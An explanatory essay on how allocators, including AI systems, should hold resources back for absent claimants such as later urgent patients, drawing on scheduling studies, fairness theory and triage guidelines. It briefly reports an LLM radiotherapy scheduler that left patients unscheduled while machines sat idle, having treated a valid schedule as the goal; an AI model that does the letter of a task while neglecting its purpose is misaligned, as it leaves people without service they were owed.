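# How an AI allocator should treat absent claimants when dividing shared resources

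## What an allocator decides when some claimants have not appeared

A clinic has one appointment left today. A patient with a routine complaint is asking for it, and the clinic must answer now, without knowing whether someone with an urgent problem will call in the afternoon. General practices in England face a version of this choice every day. Their 2026/27 contract requires them to deal on the same day with every patient they judge clinically urgent, according to NHS England's *Recording same day appointments for all clinically urgent patients*. For other requests, a practice need only tell the patient by the end of the next working day how and when it will handle the matter, according to the BMA's *GP contract changes England 2026/27*, a guide from the doctors' trade union. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported that a practice can also meet its duty to an urgent patient by pointing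 them to a more suitable service.

The same problem arises wherever requests for a limited resource come in one at a time. An *allocator* is the system that decides, request by request, who gets how much. A *claimant* is a person or group with a reason to receive some of the resource, and an *absent claimant* is one who has not made a request when the allocator decides. The *reserve* is the part of the resource that the allocator holds back for absent claimants. The *release* is the step of opening the reserved units to everyone, which the allocator can take if the expected claimants seem unlikely to come.

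A claimant's *fill rate* is the share of its need that the allocator meets, so a hospital that needs 100 ventilators and gets 40 has a fill rate of 0.4. *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz, 2021) uses this measure in a model where the allocator gives each claimant a single allocation on arrival and can never revise it.

### Three kinds of absent claimant

People are absent for quite different reasons, and a reserve does not help all of them.

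Some absent claimants will ask later, and a reserve is the natural tool for them. The clinic does not know who will ring this afternoon, but it has a fair idea how many people usually do. Demand on computing clusters follows similar patterns. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GFS*, studied a cluster of 10,365 GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) at the Chinese company Alibaba, and found that demand from the organisations they tracked rose every day between ten in the morning and midnight.

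Others need the resource now but do not ask, because they have not heard of it or cannot get through the application. Welfare researchers call this non-take-up, which Valerie Frey of the OECD defines as eligible people not receiving a benefit or service. In Belgium, 37% to 51% of eligible working-age people do not take up social assistance, according to the OECD's *Modernising access to social protection*, and in France about a third of eligible households miss the minimum income benefit in any quarter. Frey notes that people with few resources are the least likely to respond to reminders, so reminders help the people in greatest need the least.

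*The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) lists limited digital literacy, language, disability and unstable internet access among the things that keep patients from using online forms. An allocator's own intake system can also be a barrier. Landymore (2026), in *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor*, reported complaints from British patients who gave up on seeing a doctor because an AI "receptionist" could not understand them. But AI can also make access easier. In a trial at one Sussex practice, an AI triage tool in the health service's app cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. The tool is due to reach all the app's users by April 2028. Holding a slot until evening doesn't help a patient who gave up that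 morning, and a forecast based on booking records will miss such patients because they aren't in the records. They need an easier way to apply, or someone to go and find them.

Finally, some claimants are absent because their need does not exist yet. In spring 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was rationing the US stockpile of emergency medical supplies while the COVID-19 epidemic had barely begun in much of the country. Projections from 1 April showed demand for intensive-care beds peaking within a week in five states and after 21 April in twenty others, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. A hospital in one of those twenty states had no shortage to report. FEMA gave priority to facilities that would run out within 72 hours, and a stock of protective gear that would normally have lasted a year was gone in weeks.

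There is no sharp line between a later request and a later need. Some of the clinic's afternoon callers already have a fever in the morning, and others are still well. The difference hardly affects how many slots to reserve today, because both groups will want one by evening. It matters more when the need is months away and may never arise, because the allocator then has no record of similar days to estimate it from.

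### Compute queues, clinic slots and grant budgets

Three properties of the resource largely determine how much is lost by holding a reserve and how easily the allocator can correct a mistake.

| | Does an unused unit expire? | Can the allocator take a unit back? | Can the allocator split a unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute queue | Yes, hour by hour | Often, from low-priority jobs, which may lose their work | Less than before: large AI jobs need whole machines |
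| Clinic slots | Yes, at the appointed time | Before the visit, with effort and the patient's consent | No |
| Grant budget | No, unless the funder's rules make it lapse at year end | Before payment; seldom once the recipient has spent it | Yes |

The loss from holding a reserve for absent claimants depends on whether the resource expires. An hour of a doctor's or a GPU's time can't be saved for later, so any reserved hour that nobody uses is wasted. A grant fund that holds money back in March still has it in June, so the only loss is that the March applicants went without or had to wait.

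*Preemption* means taking a resource back from its current user when a higher-priority claimant arrives. It is easiest in computing. Cloud companies sell spare GPUs at discounts of 60% to 90% but may reclaim them, typically with about 30 seconds' warning, and a job then loses any progress it has not saved. Some allocations in computing are final, however. High-priority jobs on the Alibaba cluster keep their machines until they finish, and one job in a hundred ran for 19.8 days or longer. Preemption is harder in a clinic because other patients have to agree to move. To make room for one urgent patient, staff look for appointments they can move, find an equivalent machine, phone the affected patients, negotiate new times and wait for them to agree, as Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling*.

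When a resource is divisible, the allocator can compromise by giving the present claimant part of what they ask for and keeping the rest. *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* (Averbakh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that ventilators, food boxes and housing units cannot be split, so when two groups compete for a single unit, one gets it and the other gets nothing. Compute used to be easier to divide. In 2020 about 80% of the requests on Alibaba's production clusters were for a fraction of a GPU. By October 2024 nearly all were for whole GPUs, and 70% were for a full machine with eight of them.

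### Idle units and empty-handed latecomers

An allocator that provides for absent claimants can go wrong in two ways. It can hold a unit for somebody who never comes, leaving it unused when a present claimant needed it, or it can hold too little and have nothing left for a late claimant with a strong need. Hassanzadeh, Kreačić and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Fair Resource Allocation under a Markov Decision Process Framework*, treat these risks as inseparable because fairness over time requires a reserve for expected demand, and the reserve goes to waste if the demand does not arrive.

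Better rules reduce these errors, but no rule removes them. Manshadi and colleagues give a small example with two possible claimants, each wanting one unit, and three equally likely outcomes: nobody asks, only the first claimant asks, or both do. Suppose the allocator has a single unit, which it can split. When the first claimant asks, there is a one-half chance that the second will too. If the allocator hands over the whole unit and the second claimant arrives, nothing is left for them. If it keeps half back and nobody else comes, the first claimant has gone short needlessly.

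An allocator that could wait until evening to decide would avoid both errors. The *hindsight benchmark* is the best allocation an allocator could have made if it had known all arrivals in advance, and *regret* is the difference in value between that allocation and the one it made. An allocator that must decide immediately cannot count on reaching the benchmark, but the benchmark is still a common standard for comparing rules.

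Both errors can occur in the same cluster. On the Alibaba cluster in October 2024, jobs occupied only 63% to 74% of the high-end GPUs on average, while the median job that needed eight GPUs at once waited 4.8 hours. Some of the unused GPUs were idle because the scheduler had scattered jobs and left free GPUs in groups too small for the large requests, not because they were held in reserve. The opposite problem occurred at busy hours. The operator had no forecast of high-priority demand and over-committed the quota for low-priority jobs by 41.2%, and high-priority jobs then displaced many of them.

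*First come, first served*, the rule that grants each request in order of arrival until nothing is left, sets the reserve for absent claimants at zero. Manshadi and colleagues remark that efficiency alone is easy to achieve this way, because early requests use up the entire supply, but that the result can be unfair to patients in places where the need appears later. Arrival order is one of several principles that institutions have found workable. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, draws on the philosopher Jon Elster's catalogue of these principles, which lists waiting time, lotteries, greatest need, best expected outcome and greatest improvement. Anyone who programs a queue has chosen one of them, and has taken a position on whether people who have not yet asked have a claim.

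Sometimes an allocator should reserve nothing for later claimants. Averbakh and colleagues cite Srinivasan and Xu's result that, when each request is for one unit and all requests are drawn from the same unknown distribution, accepting every request while the budget lasts serves groups most evenly. No group tends to come late in that setting, so the order of arrival favours nobody. At a clinic, by contrast, patients with new infections tend to ask later than patients who want routine visits, which can be booked days ahead.

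### Software that optimises and models that decide in words

Two kinds of system now make these decisions or help to make them. One forecasts demand as numbers and then computes an allocation. The other is a *large language model* (LLM), an AI model trained on text, which reads a description of the situation and writes out what to do.

GFS, which Duan and colleagues built for Alibaba, is a current example of forecasting and optimising. Its first component estimates how many GPUs each organisation's high-priority jobs will need over the coming hours, giving a range of probabilities rather than a single figure. The second uses that estimate, along with recent eviction rates and waiting times, to set a quota for low-priority jobs. The GPUs outside the quota are in effect the reserve. The third places each job on a machine, and if no GPU is free for a high-priority job, it identifies the low-priority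 jobs it can stop with the least disruption. In production, GFS cut evictions of low-priority jobs by 33.0% and their queuing delays by 44.1%, and on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs it was worth roughly $460,000 a month.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.4 as a radiotherapy scheduler that worked from written instructions. They gave it the clinic's rules in plain language, the current calendar and the day's new patients, but no optimisation software or way to run code, and it wrote the schedule in about five minutes. Over a simulated year with 1,400 new patients and three treatment machines, its schedules broke none of the hard rules. Staff can change its priorities by adding a sentence to the prompt. When the researchers asked it to keep patients on the same machine where possible, the share of treatments that switched machine fell from 52.4% to 9.4%. The wording can also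 cause errors that nobody notices at first. Under early versions of the prompt, the model left patients unscheduled while machines stood free, because it interpreted its task as producing a valid schedule rather than a complete one.

The simulation contained no urgent additions, so it does not show how the model would treat a patient who has not yet called. An earlier experiment has a similar gap. Jadhav, Deelman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM-Based Reasoning for Multiobjective HPC Job Scheduling*, had LLMs run a simulated supercomputer by writing a "Thought" and then an "Action", such as starting a job or delaying. The agent could have kept machines free on purpose by delaying, but its prompt listed the free machines, the waiting jobs and past decisions, with no estimate of the jobs still to come.

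An LLM that makes decisions in words can be swayed by things that would not affect a formula. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested LLMs as allocators of welfare and found that limiting the length of their answers pushed them towards higher total returns and less fairness, although the goal had not changed. Perhaps for such reasons, LLMs seldom make the final decision in practice. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, a November 2026 survey, discusses five systems in which an LLM improves the design of computing infrastructure, and only one of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, is reported to be in production use. There the LLM writes the scheduling rule in advance and ordinary software applies it. In clinics, the booking agent CareConnect, presented by Hasan, Salman and colleagues in *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026), uses an LLM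 to converse with patients and book, change or cancel appointments, but fixed rules take over when a message suggests an emergency. In the British health service, people still review the final decisions in AI-supported triage, and fully automatic allocation of appointments is not widespread, according to the background in a May 2026 protocol by Shaw and colleagues for an evaluation of such tools. They expect to complete the evaluation by the end of January 2027.

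### A clinic with 20 slots

Both sorts of allocator face the same arithmetic, which an invented clinic can illustrate. The clinic has 20 slots a day. Routine patients book first, and there are always more than enough to fill every slot. Urgent patients call afterwards, five a day on average. Each visit takes one slot, unused slots do not carry over to the next day, and the clinic does not cancel bookings. A routine visit is worth 1 and an urgent visit 4. These values are assumptions, and a real clinic would have to argue about them.

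The clinic chooses only its *protection level*, the number of whole slots it closes to lower-priority requests, which here are the routine ones. At a protection level of zero, it sees 20 routine patients, scores 20 and turns away every urgent caller. If it protects five slots, to match the average number of urgent calls, the result depends on the day. On a day with two urgent calls, it sees 15 routine patients and two urgent ones, leaves three slots empty and scores 23; with hindsight it would have scored 26. On a day with eight urgent calls, it scores 35, against 44 with hindsight, and three urgent patients go without. The forecast is off by three calls on each day, but the regret is 3 on the quiet day and 9 on the busy one. The best protection level therefore depends on how often quiet and busy days occur, which the average doesn't show.

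## Whether people who have not appeared have a claim

The 20-slot clinic counted an urgent visit as worth 4 whether or not the patient had called yet. But a doctor might agree that the afternoon's callers matter and still think she owes more to the patient who is asking now. If people who have not appeared count for less than those present, the clinic should reserve fewer slots than its values imply, and if they count for nothing, it should reserve none, however good its forecast is.

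### Why arrival time is a weak reason

Two patients with the same illness and prospects do not seem to deserve different treatment because one rang at nine and the other at three. When arrival time does look like a good reason to favour someone, it usually reflects something else that matters. A patient who has spent three months on a waiting list has endured a delay that a newcomer may not have. That is a reason to count how long people have suffered rather than how long they have been on the list, because someone who took three months to reach it may have suffered just as long.

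Arrival time also depends on circumstances that few people would accept as grounds for rationing. In *Systemising triage*, Meier (2022) compared 13 national guidelines for rationing intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic. He points out that when a patient reaches hospital depends on how far away they live, how easily they can travel, the infrastructure nearby and their own preferences, so a queue is a poor substitute for a lottery. The Canadian Medical Association rejected first come, first served partly because it disadvantages people who catch the virus later in a pandemic. When software takes requests online, people with a good connection and early news of the scheme get the same sort of head start as patients who live near the hospital.

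Some people defend serving claimants in order of arrival. Meier classes the rule as partly libertarian because people have some control over when they join a queue, and an allocator that ignored arrival time altogether would give nobody a reason to apply promptly. The argument against arrival time shows that being early is a poor ground for preference, but it does not follow that an allocator owes anything to somebody who may never turn up.

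### Claims in proportion to their strength

In the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, as Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, a person has a claim to a good when someone has a duty to that very person to provide it. It is not enough that she would benefit. Piller gives the example of a cook who needs an onion for dinner. She may have a claim on a neighbour she has helped in the past, but hardly on the whole street.

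Claims ought to be satisfied, and in proportion to their strength. Broome counts only the second requirement as fairness, so if two people with equal claims both get nothing, their treatment is perfectly fair, although it may well be wrong to waste a good that one of them could have used.

Both errors the clinic could make fit this scheme. If it fills all 20 slots in the morning and then turns away an urgent caller, a strong claim gets nothing while weaker claims get everything, which is unfair. If protected slots stay empty, some routine patients' claims go unsatisfied without benefit to anyone. A reserve therefore protects proportion at some risk to satisfaction, and Broome's theory does not determine how much satisfaction to risk for the sake of proportion.

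A person can hold a claim of this kind before anyone has identified them. At nine in the morning the clinic cannot say who will ring at three, but that patient already exists, is probably on the practice's list, and may already be feverish. So even if a duty to a particular person requires that person to exist, it does not require the clinic to know who they are. Similarly, a driver has a duty of care to whoever is around the next bend without knowing their name, and English practices' contractual duty to urgent patients exists before the phone rings.

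The case is harder when the need does not exist yet. If nobody in the clinic's area has a fever this morning, the most one can say is that anyone who develops one will then have a claim. The probability that a claim will arise does not affect how strong it will be. If a caller has suspected sepsis, her claim is no weaker because, six hours earlier, there was only an even chance that anyone would call with it. The clinic should use that probability to decide how many slots to hold, and prioritize her by need once she calls.

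For some goods, people may have no claim until the allocator offers something. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), building on Broome, note in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that the best candidate for a job has no claim to work at a company with no openings. By the same reasoning, a grant fund owes little to a researcher who has not yet thought of her project. The fund might still save money because next year's projects could be better, but it would be doing so for the greater benefit rather than out of fairness to her.

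### The person at the door

Turning away a present claimant causes a certain loss for an uncertain gain to an absent one. The strength of this argument depends on how likely each unit is to be needed, and an allocator can be nearly certain that someone will come without knowing who. Suppose urgent calls to a clinic arrive independently, at an average of five a day. Fewer than one day in a hundred will pass with no urgent calls, so the first slot the clinic reserves for them will almost certainly be used. It would need a tenth reserved slot on only about 3% of days.

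Another argument is based on relationships. Meier cites ethicists who hold that admission to intensive care begins a relationship of care and trust between patient and staff, which deserves protection. That would explain why doctors feel an obligation to patients they have examined that they don't feel to next week's patients. The argument is weaker for booking software, which usually hasn't examined anyone, though the hospital that runs it may have made its own promises.

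The *rule of rescue* is the pull to save an identified person even when the same resources would do more good elsewhere. An identified person is one the decision-maker can pick out, such as the patient in the corridor, while a statistical person is known only as part of a number, such as one of the five expected callers. Physical presence seems to add to the pull. *Planning and understanding the intensive care network* reports on focus groups about intensive care in Rio de Janeiro, where one doctor talked about a "Mr. X" at another location who needed a bed. The doctor had three such patients in the emergency room and concluded, "My problem is here, not there." Mr. X was a known individual with a current need, but the doctor still put the patients in the emergency room first.

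Kohn, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2011), in *Rule of rescue or the good of the many?*, measured this pull by surveying national samples of American intensive-care staff. They got complete answers from 684 of 2,206 physicians and 438 of 988 nurses. Respondents had to allocate their last bed to one of two patients. One was gravely ill, with little chance of survival. The other was dead or dying, but aggressive treatment would preserve the patient's organs for transplant into recipients whom the staff would never see. The researchers also varied the benefit to the recipients, setting it at either 5 or 30 years of life gained.

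Among physicians, 45.9% gave the bed to the gravely ill patient, as did 32.6% of nurses. Raising the benefit from 5 life-years to 30 had only small and inconsistent effects, which is not what one would expect if they were weighing one good against another. Their explanations fit a sense of duty better. The most common reason for choosing the identifiable patient, given by 65% of physicians and 75% of nurses, was a strong obligation to identifiable living patients.

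Most respondents in both professions did not choose the gravely ill patient, so the rule of rescue was a minority position even among intensive-care staff. Some people may also be uncomfortable with giving a bed to a dead patient for the sake of the organs, whoever benefits, and that discomfort has nothing to do with absence. In addition, transplant recipients are already ill, whereas some of a clinic's later callers are still well. The study is good evidence that many clinicians feel a special duty to the patient they can see, but it does not show whether they are right. An allocator trained on clinicians' past decisions could learn the rule of rescue without anyone having chosen it.

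### One last bed

Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge a policy beforehand, by the prospects it gives each person, or afterward, by who actually loses. The two approaches can give very different answers, as a hypothetical case shows.

A hospital has one intensive-care bed left and cannot take it back once a patient is in it. A patient who needs it at noon has a 30% chance of surviving with it. There is a 60% chance that one more patient will arrive by midnight, and that patient would have an 80% chance of surviving with the bed. Neither patient would survive without it. Giving the bed to the noon patient saves 0.30 lives on average, and keeping it for the possible later patient saves 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

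Suppose the hospital chooses its policy months earlier, when everyone is well. If each resident is equally likely to become the noon patient or the evening patient, keeping the bed improves everybody's chance of surviving such a day, so they all have reason to agree to it, including the person who later becomes the noon patient. But this agreement depends on equal risks. If townspeople always arrive by noon and people from an outlying valley always arrive in the evening, keeping the bed helps only the valley and giving it away helps only the town.

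At noon on the day itself, the noon patient stands to lose a 30% chance of survival. The 0.48 lives on the other side are spread over nearly 100,000 people, each of whom stands to gain about one chance in 200,000. If we compare individuals one at a time, nobody else has nearly as much at stake. So concern for each person's prospects supports keeping the reserve when we decide in advance, but rescuing the patient when we decide at noon.

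The hospital can also judge each policy by who actually loses. On six such days in ten, an evening patient arrives. If the bed has gone, that patient loses an 80% chance of survival, while the noon patient would have lost a 30% chance if the hospital had kept the bed. By midnight both patients are equally identifiable. On the other four days nobody comes, and keeping the bed deprives the noon patient of that 30% chance without helping anyone. The hospital must decide without knowing which sort of day it is. If it weights each loss by its probability, it should keep the bed whenever the chance of an evening patient is above 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or 37.5%. Someone who thinks it especially bad for a patient to die beside an empty bed will want a higher threshold.

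An allocator applies the same rule to thousands of requests, and its designers choose that rule before they know who will benefit. This is a reason to give weight to people's prospects as they stood months earlier, provided that the risks are spread evenly. Where one group always comes late, the rule cannot be in everyone's interest, so the designers have to compare the groups' prospects directly.

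### What people leave for those who come after them

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes a game that tested whether people in practice leave anything for claimants they will never meet. Five players, called a generation, shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If together they took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next generation. If they took more, every later generation got nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance that another generation would follow. The players gained nothing from leaving units behind.

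When each player chose alone, 68% took their fair share of 10 units or less, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four still had a full pool, and by the fourth generation none did. If four players take 10 units each and a fifth takes 20, the total is 60, so one greedy player can undo the others' restraint.

The researchers then let the players vote. Each of the five proposed an amount, and everyone received the median proposal. All 20 pools in this version survived until their games ended. Under this rule, three moderate players can overrule two greedy ones. The vote also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did, and the share of cooperative players rose to 88%. The benefit largely disappeared when the vote bound only three players and left the other two free. In simulations built from the players' decisions, 1.5%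 of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% under full voting.

Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, told some players only that the safe limit lay between 30 and 50 units, and voting still protected the shared pool far better than individual choice. But *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) found that letting members of a generation punish one another was only partly successful. Groups also leave more for future people when one member has to speak for them, according to research summarised in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*.

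People's generosity depends on who they think will benefit. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) generally found more cooperation when players had a 50% chance of receiving the resource in the next round. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two experiments, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants, in which people chose the sustainable option more often when the later group was their own. The second experiment compared Japan and China as national groups. If present claimants or their representatives choose the size of a reserve, they may therefore be stingy towards the latecomers least like them.

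In these games, the players were keeping units for themselves, whereas an allocator divides resources among other people. Restraint was also unusually productive, because a pool that kept half its units refilled completely, while a clinic that holds back a slot has only that slot to offer later. The advantage of a binding rule probably still carries over. Most of the players were willing to provide for later groups, but leaving the decision to individuals let a minority deplete the pool. A hospital whose staff can each give a reserved slot to a deserving patient might lose its reserve in the same way.

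### Priority after some groups have had their turn

So far we have treated a claimant's priority as fixed. Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, suspected that people's views change as an allocation proceeds. They asked 33 online workers to imagine an epidemic with a scarce cure and choose between two distribution plans in each of 20 questions. Each plan gave the cure to one group per phase. The six groups were the elderly, the medically vulnerable, people with dependants, people who had followed public-health advice, military personnel and essential workers. Each question showed how many people in each group would be cured, die or remain at risk.

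The researchers modelled each respondent's moral score for an outcome as a sum over groups, in which group *i* contributes *w*ᵢ × min(*x*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ). *x*ᵢ is the share of the group that has received the cure, *w*ᵢ is the group's weight, and *c*ᵢ is the share the respondent considers enough. Suppose someone gives caregivers a weight of 3 and a ceiling of 40%, and the elderly a weight of 2 and a ceiling of 80%. That person favours caregivers until 40% of them have the cure and then switches to the elderly, because more doses for caregivers no longer raise the score.

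When few people had the cure, respondents on average ranked caregivers first. As coverage rose, the elderly and those who had followed public-health advice gained priority, and military personnel dropped to last place. With 33 respondents, the study could not establish statistical significance, and it does not recommend averaging as a way to combine moral views. Still, if people think this way, a history of being served late is morally relevant. A group whose members have mostly not appeared will have a low *x*ᵢ, so its next member may deserve more priority than a member of a group that came early and is already well supplied.

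### What triage guidelines do about latecomers

Official bodies disagree about whether to allocate resources in order of arrival. In Meier's comparison, only the British Medical Association and the Spanish Ministry of Health actively endorsed first come, first served, while the Canadian, Pakistani and Swiss bodies explicitly rejected it. Even the Spanish ministry noted that the rule could favour patients with less urgent conditions or poor prospects over those who would benefit most.

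The *Israeli Position Paper* (Steinberg, Levy-Lahad and colleagues, 2020), written by an Israeli commission, allows arrival order only as a last tie-break between patients of equal medical priority. The commission held that protecting the whole population comes first in a severe shortage, even though some individual patients may lose out. It wrote no rule about keeping beds free, but it made room for later patients in other ways. Hospitals should plan early in the pandemic to restrict non-urgent admissions, and doctors may need a stricter threshold for intensive care at its peak. The state should also distribute beds between regions according to expected as well as actual demand, so the ministry takes account of people who are not yet ill, even if a doctor assigning a bed does not.

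The case for holding treatment in reserve for future patients depends largely on whether a hospital can withdraw treatment it has already given. The British Medical Association and its Australian and New Zealand counterpart for intensive care saw no ethically significant difference between refusing treatment and withdrawing it. The British guidance also allowed doctors to take treatment from a stable patient if a newcomer had a markedly better prognosis. Under that rule, a hospital can fill its last bed and still treat such a newcomer, but the patient already in the bed may lose treatment. Israeli law, by contrast, appeared to forbid doctors to withdraw a ventilator. The commission split roughly evenly on whether they should be able to, and postponed the question. A ventilator given to one patient at noon would have been unavailable to another that evening, and a reserve matters most in that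 situation.

Military medicine comes closer to explicitly reserving resources for people who have not yet appeared. *In a mass casualty situation*, a discussion guide on military medical ethics, considers whether a field hospital may keep beds empty for soldiers who have yet to be wounded. International humanitarian law allows distinctions between the wounded only on medical grounds. The guide infers from the Geneva Conventions that forces need not treat non-urgent civilian cases, and it cites M. L. Gross's argument that they may hold beds for future operations out of military necessity. Only a military commander with legal advice can make that decision; a medical commander cannot. The reserve therefore rests more on the needs of the operation than on any claim of the future casualties, and it offers little support for holding beds in a civilian hospital. Civilian hospitals could more easily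 adopt the practice of taking the decision away from the doctor at the bedside.

Civilian staff can be uneasy about reserves even when they accept the aim. In *Equity and ethnicity in the ICU*, a small interview study, Fenton, Willing and colleagues asked intensive-care decision-makers in New Zealand about reserving beds for Māori patients. The reason for such a reserve is that a rule of saving the most lives can penalise people whose health is worse because of past injustice. The participants agreed that Māori health inequities were urgent but were reluctant to support the reserve. They worried that a hospital might deny someone an available bed for not being Māori, and that measures targeted by ethnicity struggle to win public support.

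These are separate objections. Someone could accept keeping a bed empty for the next urgent patient of any background but object to keeping one for a particular group, or the other way round. Some researchers suggest using deprivation in place of ethnicity, but Fenton and colleagues cite evidence from New Zealand that ethnicity marks high health need even after controlling for deprivation. A designer who used deprivation instead would miss some of the people the reserve was for.

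### Whether a lottery helps people who are not there

If arrival order is arbitrary, an allocator could draw lots. Piller traces the modern debate to a dispute between two economists. In 1955 John Harsanyi derived utilitarianism from axioms of rational choice. This implies that if giving a good to either of two people would be equally valuable, tossing a coin between them is no better than picking one. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer. On Broome's theory, it is fairer because it gives equal claims an equal chance, even though it cannot give both people the good.

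Jain and colleagues apply this idea to machine learning. In their basic version, each of *n* people has a claim with a score from 0 to 1, and the allocator draws the winners one by one. A person's chance in each draw is their score divided by the total score of everyone still in the pool. If two people with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 compete for one unit, their chances are two-thirds and one-third. Everyone with a genuine claim therefore has some chance of winning, and stronger claims have better odds. Critics object that nobody can calculate the strength of a claim. Jain and colleagues reply that every way of allocating scarce goods faces this problem, and that uncertainty about the scores is a further reason not to let the top score win every time.

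They also want to keep the same people from being rejected everywhere. Suppose five funders each accept 20% of the same applicants, who all have equally strong claims. If the funders use identical software with a fixed ranking, 80% of applicants get nothing. If each funder holds its own lottery, about 33% (0.8⁵) get nothing.

None of this applies to an absent claimant, because the *n* people are those already in the pool. Someone who applies after the draw had no chance in it, however strong their claim, so by the paper's own standard the lottery treats them as if they had no claim. A lottery among present claimants removes the advantage of arriving at nine instead of ten, but people who arrive before the draw still have an advantage over those who don't.

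Two changes would help. The allocator can collect requests for a set period and hold the draw at the end, so that the order in which people apply within that period doesn't matter. This suits grants and school places but not patients who need an answer immediately. Alternatively, it can add blank tickets to the draw and, when one wins, hold the slot for someone it expects later. Suppose there is one slot, two people are present, a third will come with a probability of one-half, and all three have equal claims. With one blank ticket, each person has a one-in-three chance, including the latecomer if she comes. The slot is wasted one time in six, when the blank ticket wins and she doesn't come. This kind of lottery reserves a random number of slots, so an allocator with many slots could get much the same result more predictably by reserving a fixed number.

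Lotteries have little official support in intensive care. Among the bodies Meier compared, only the Canadian Medical Association recommended them, and only for patients with similar prognoses. The Swiss academy advised against them.

### When each side's argument is strongest

The present claimant has the better case when refusal would do grave and permanent harm and the later claimant is either unlikely to come or likely to need the resource less. In the last-bed example, the present patient has the better case once the chance of an evening patient drops below 37.5%. A prior commitment, such as a course of treatment already under way, strengthens the case further. Being visible now is a weaker reason, since a patient who arrives in the evening will be just as visible then.

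Absent claimants have a better case than people already asking if the allocator can predict how many will come, even if not who, and if they will need the resource more. Their case is stronger still if the institution has undertaken to serve the population they belong to and they come late for reasons outside their control. The clinic's urgent callers meet most of these conditions, and a routine patient can often come on another day without much harm. Next year's applicants to a grant fund may have hardly any claim yet. But the fund can keep its money for later, so even a weak reason to provide for them may justify holding some back, as long as this year's applicants can wait without serious harm.

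## Forecasting who is still to come

An allocator has the strongest case for keeping something back when it can predict how many people will come. To decide whether to hold a sixth slot for urgent patients, a clinic needs the probability that at least six will call, and for a seventh slot it needs the probability that at least seven will. A useful forecast therefore covers every possible number of arrivals instead of predicting a single number, and it changes as the day or the funding round goes on. The forecaster in Alibaba's GPU scheduler similarly gives a range of probabilities.

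### Why an average misleads

The clinic with 20 slots reserved five to match its average of five urgent calls a day. It still had empty slots on a quiet day and turned patients away on a busy one. How often this happens depends on how much the number of calls varies from day to day.

When people fall ill independently and at a steady rate, the number of calls a day roughly follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard formula for counts of such events. With an average of five calls, there is an 88% chance of at least three, a 56% chance of at least five and a 13% chance of at least eight. Five protected slots would, on average, leave 0.9 urgent patients a day without an appointment and 0.9 slots a day empty, even though the clinic has forecast the average correctly.

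Arrivals are harder to provide for when they rise together, as when flu spreads through a town or researchers on a shared computing cluster face the same conference deadline. Suppose half of the clinic's days are quiet, averaging two urgent calls, and half are busy, averaging eight, and nobody can tell in the morning which kind of day it will be. The overall average is again five, but ten or more patients call on 14% of days, compared with 3% when calls are independent. Five protected slots then leave an average of 1.6 urgent patients a day without an appointment.

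Pooling a reserve across clinics helps much less when surges hit all of them at once. A network of 100 such clinics would receive about 500 urgent calls a day on average. If the calls were independent, 550 protected slots would be enough on about 99 days in 100. If the same outbreak made every clinic busy at once, about 800 people would call on half the days, and the network would turn away about 250 people on each of those days.

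The morning's calls can help the clinic tell whether a day is quiet or busy. Suppose that calls are spread evenly, so that half usually come by noon, and that four urgent patients have already called. If calls are independent and the average is steady, the morning's count doesn't change the afternoon forecast, and the clinic should still expect 2.5 more calls. Subtracting four from the daily average of five, and so expecting one more, would be right only if the clinic knew that exactly five patients would call. If days are either quiet or busy, four calls by noon make a busy day more likely. They happen on 19.5% of busy days but only 1.5% of quiet ones, so the probability of a busy day rises from 50% to 0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.015), or 93%, and the clinic should expect 3.8 more calls. If nobody had called by noon, it should expect 1.1.

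An allocator running a grant fund can update its forecast in the same way if it knows when people usually apply. If most applications arrive in the last week, a quiet first month is little reason to shrink the reserve.

### Patients missing from the records

*Censored demand* is need that is missing from the records because the allocator turned people away or because they never asked. For example, if eight urgent patients call and the clinic has reserved six slots for them, it sees six and turns two away. If it records only visits, its records will show six urgent patients that day instead of eight.

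A model trained on these records will keep the reserve too small, and more years of data will not correct this. No day's entry can exceed the number of protected slots, so the average can't either. A clinic that sets its reserve to last year's average entry can therefore keep or lower the reserve, but never raise it.

Refusals may also discourage people from calling, which shrinks the next forecast further. The table shows an invented clinic where an average of eight people a day need urgent care every year, and all of them call at first. Each year the clinic protects enough daily slots for the average number of urgent patients it saw per day the year before, rounded to a whole slot. For every two callers it refuses on an average day, one fewer person a day calls the next year.

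| Year | Urgent calls a day | Protected slots | Patients seen | Callers refused | People in need but not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 6 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 6 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 5 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
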